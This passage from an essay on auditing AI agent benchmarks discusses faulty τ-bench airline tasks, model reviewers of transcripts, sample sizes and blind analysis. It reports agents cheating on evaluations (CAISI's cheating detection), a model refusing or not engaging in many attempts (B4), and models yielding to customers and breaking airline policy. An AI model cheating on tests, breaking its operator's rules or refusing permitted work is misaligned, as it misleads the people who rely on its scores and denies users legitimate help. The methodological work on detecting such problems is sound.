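A task that a leading model never solves is also worth checking early. Anthropic says a 0% success rate over many trials is most often a sign of a broken task. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so a score of zero over that many attempts suggests that something is blocking the agent completely.

The obstacle might be a broken task, but the agent might also refuse every time, or the task might be far beyond its ability. Anthropic's advice suits benchmarks of tasks that competent people can do, but it is less useful for a test made up of problems that no system has solved, where complete failure is expected.

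A stronger sign of a fault is that better agents do worse on a task. Anthropic describes tasks from METR that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

### Half the tasks in an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues used both signs to investigate the airline tasks in τ-bench. In results from 13 models on 50 tasks, they looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these tasks to develop a rubric for two reviewer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the transcripts of failed runs together with the airline's policy and the answer key.

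The rubric favors the benchmark by having the reviewer look for the agent's errors first. The reviewer checks whether the agent broke the written policy, then whether it ignored what the customer asked for. If it did either, the failure stands. Otherwise, the reviewer looks for a conflict between the answer key and either the policy or the database, or for a request that people could reasonably read in more than one way.

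People then checked each task and found that 25 of the 50 were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors, including one where the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

The main measure was pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five. Averaged over the models, it was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the 25 faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%.

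Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' ability by about half. They may be right, but they removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. The 40.0% would be the correct score for the whole benchmark only if the repaired tasks were about as easy as the others. They also started their search from tasks that agents failed, which would favour hard tasks as well as broken ones. However, difficulty alone doesn't explain why better agents did relatively badly, and Kirgis and colleagues name a specific defect in each task they removed.

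The transcripts also showed that models with similar scores can behave differently in ways that would matter to a company choosing a customer service agent. On 13 sound tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and break the airline's policy, although the two had roughly the same pass^5.

### How far to trust a model that reads transcripts

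Kirgis and colleagues compared their own verdicts on the 50 tasks with those of the two reviewer models and of a team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark independently:

| Reviewer | Faulty tasks found, of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, of 25 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 20 | 4 | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 96% | 73% |

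The models missed very few faulty tasks but flagged many sound ones. Their precision would be much lower on a benchmark with fewer faulty tasks, because they would have more sound tasks to flag by mistake. If only 10% of the tasks were faulty and GPT-5 made errors at the same rates, 18% of its flags would be correct.

The recall figures may be too high, because Kirgis and colleagues made their final check after they had the models' list. People who start from a list may notice the faults on it more readily than the ones it leaves out. The correct verdicts are also uncertain, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

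Critics object that a model used to check evaluations of other models would itself need checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still check transcripts well. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 was good at spotting faults, but it also flagged almost half of the sound tasks, so its verdicts need a human check.

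CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* takes this approach to reviewer models. CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged cases and tightened the rubric. Starting with too many flags makes sense because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but nobody rereads the transcripts that the reviewer didn't flag.

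The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. They also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote several rules to make them clearer. One of these rules, for CVE-Bench, had forbidden agents to look up any extra information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code.

To find out what a reviewer misses, someone also has to read transcripts that it didn't flag, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the number of detected cases is only a minimum.

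### How many transcripts to read

The rule Ballı used for reading test items also applies to transcripts. To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty transcript, a reviewer needs to read 13 if 30% contain the fault, 44 if 10% do, and 459 if 1% do.

In the example of the sharp drop, a fault must be causing 40 of the 60 failures in every 100 attempts if the agent's ability is still 80%. Two thirds of the failed transcripts would then contain the fault, so under the rule, reading five is enough. If five failures chosen at random all turn out to be fair, the chance of a fault falls from 17% to below 0.1%.

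The rule assumes that the reader picks transcripts at random from the right group. With nine models, a fault that affects 30% of only one model's transcripts affects 3.3% of the pooled set. By this rule, finding it takes 13 transcripts from the affected model but 136 from the pooled set. Ballı therefore tells researchers to read a separate sample for every combination of model, language and prompt. Choosing transcripts because they look odd may expose a fault sooner, but it doesn't show how common the fault is.

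Readers can also overlook a fault in a case they read. If they notice it only half the time, a fault in 10% of cases is as hard to find as one in 5%, and the number they need to read rises from 44 to 90. In the example of the sharp drop, five failures that look fair would then leave a 2.6% chance of a fault instead of less than 0.1%.

Ballı's advice to read 15 to 20 items assumes a fault rate of 30%, an illustrative figure from the planted-fault experiment. It suits widespread faults, such as the truncated Turkish answers, which affected every item, but not rare faults in agent transcripts. For a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of transcripts, an evaluator would have to read 459 of them, chosen at random. Many of AISI's transcripts contained more than 10,000 words, and 459 of that length would total over 4.5 million. Evaluators looking for a fault that rare have little choice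 but to let a model do most of the reading.

### Investigating only unwelcome results

Most of these investigations checked either failures or passes, but not both. Dubois and colleagues started from a low score, and AISI manually read failed attempts. The rubric from Kirgis and colleagues ends the review as soon as there is a pass, even though an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the tasks in τ-bench Airline. CAISI's search for cheating, by contrast, could only lower scores.

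Each of these is a sensible project, but a bias creeps in when people decide what to investigate by whether they like the result. Imagine 100 evaluations of equally good models. In 20 of them a fault adds ten points to the score, in another 20 a fault takes ten points away, and the remaining 60 are correct. Every investigation finds and repairs any fault:

| What people investigate | Correct scores | Average error |
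|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 |
| Only the low scores | 80 | +2 points |
| All the scores | 100 | 0 |

Investigating only the low scores makes more of them correct but inflates the average. If a company investigates its own model's bad results but accepts its competitors' bad results, the comparison will also tend to favor its own model, even if every error it fixes is real.

Physicists noticed a similar pattern decades ago. *Blind analysis*, a 2015 *Nature* essay by Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter, describes how Richard Feynman and others found new estimates of physical constants suspiciously close to the published values. If the error bars are correct and the published value is accurate, about a third of new estimates should differ from it by more than one standard error, but fewer did. This would be expected if researchers looked harder for mistakes when their results disagreed with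 the accepted value.

Their remedy is to hide the result from the people who analyse the data. Someone alters the data so that the scientists don't know what they have found until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). The practice is common in several branches of physics, according to Inside Higher Ed. It takes at least two people, according to *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. A data manager disguises the data, and an analyst settles on a method before seeing the outcome.

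For an evaluation, the manager could add a secret number, such as 13 points, to every score. An analyst who sees 53% can't tell whether the true figure is disappointing, so they won't be tempted to stop looking for faults once the score seems right. To compare two agents, the manager could call them X and Y and assign the labels by coin toss. The analyst would then choose which runs to exclude and how to count cheating before learning which agent those choices favour. The treatment of cheating alone can change results a lot, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

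Blinding is harder to maintain when people read transcripts, because a model's style can reveal its identity. One model in AISI's study, for example, began a message with "My dearest friend". Reviewers may also need some of the hidden information. CAISI told its reviewer models whether each attempt had passed because they had difficulty determining this themselves. Partial blinding is still possible, and Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters ideally know neither the automated reviewer's decision nor the result the researcher expects.

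A blind analysis also can't expose a fault that affects the data before anyone disguises them. Ballı's token limit would have cut the Turkish answers short whether or not the analyst knew which judge was which. Blinding only keeps people from finding the faults they hope to find and missing the others, so someone still has to read the answers.

### When to withhold a score

A score does harm if the remaining explanations for it would lead to different decisions and the evaluator can't yet tell which is right. AISI faced this problem with B4, which hadn't engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so AISI said it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

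Whether to withhold a score can depend on the decision it will inform. Suppose a model passes 25% of its attempts, refuses 30% and fairly fails the rest. Without refusals, its success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 55%. That range is enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the rate exceeds 20% or 60%, because neither limit falls inside it. A limit of 40% does, so the evaluator should withhold the single figure, publish the range and try to get the model to attempt the tasks it refused.

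If a fault affected every attempt, no range is worth publishing. When a server rejects every request, the model has had no fair attempts, so its table entry should be blank, not zero. The same applies if the reference solutions fail for unknown reasons. Anthropic goes further and doesn't take any score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts.

Withholding scores can introduce the same bias as selective investigation. If a company withholds doubtful low scores but publishes doubtful high ones, the published average will be too high. Evaluators can guard against this by deciding in advance when they will withhold a score. For example, they might decide to publish no single score if more than 5% of attempts end in refusals or unreadable answers. They should also announce that they ran the test and explain why the score is missing. AISI recommends reporting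 the results of integrity checks with every evaluation.

In safety testing, readers may take a blank to mean that nobody found anything dangerous. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the passes that someone has read and confirmed. If B4 broke into a simulated server once without cheating, that is evidence that it can do so, no matter how many other attempts it refused.
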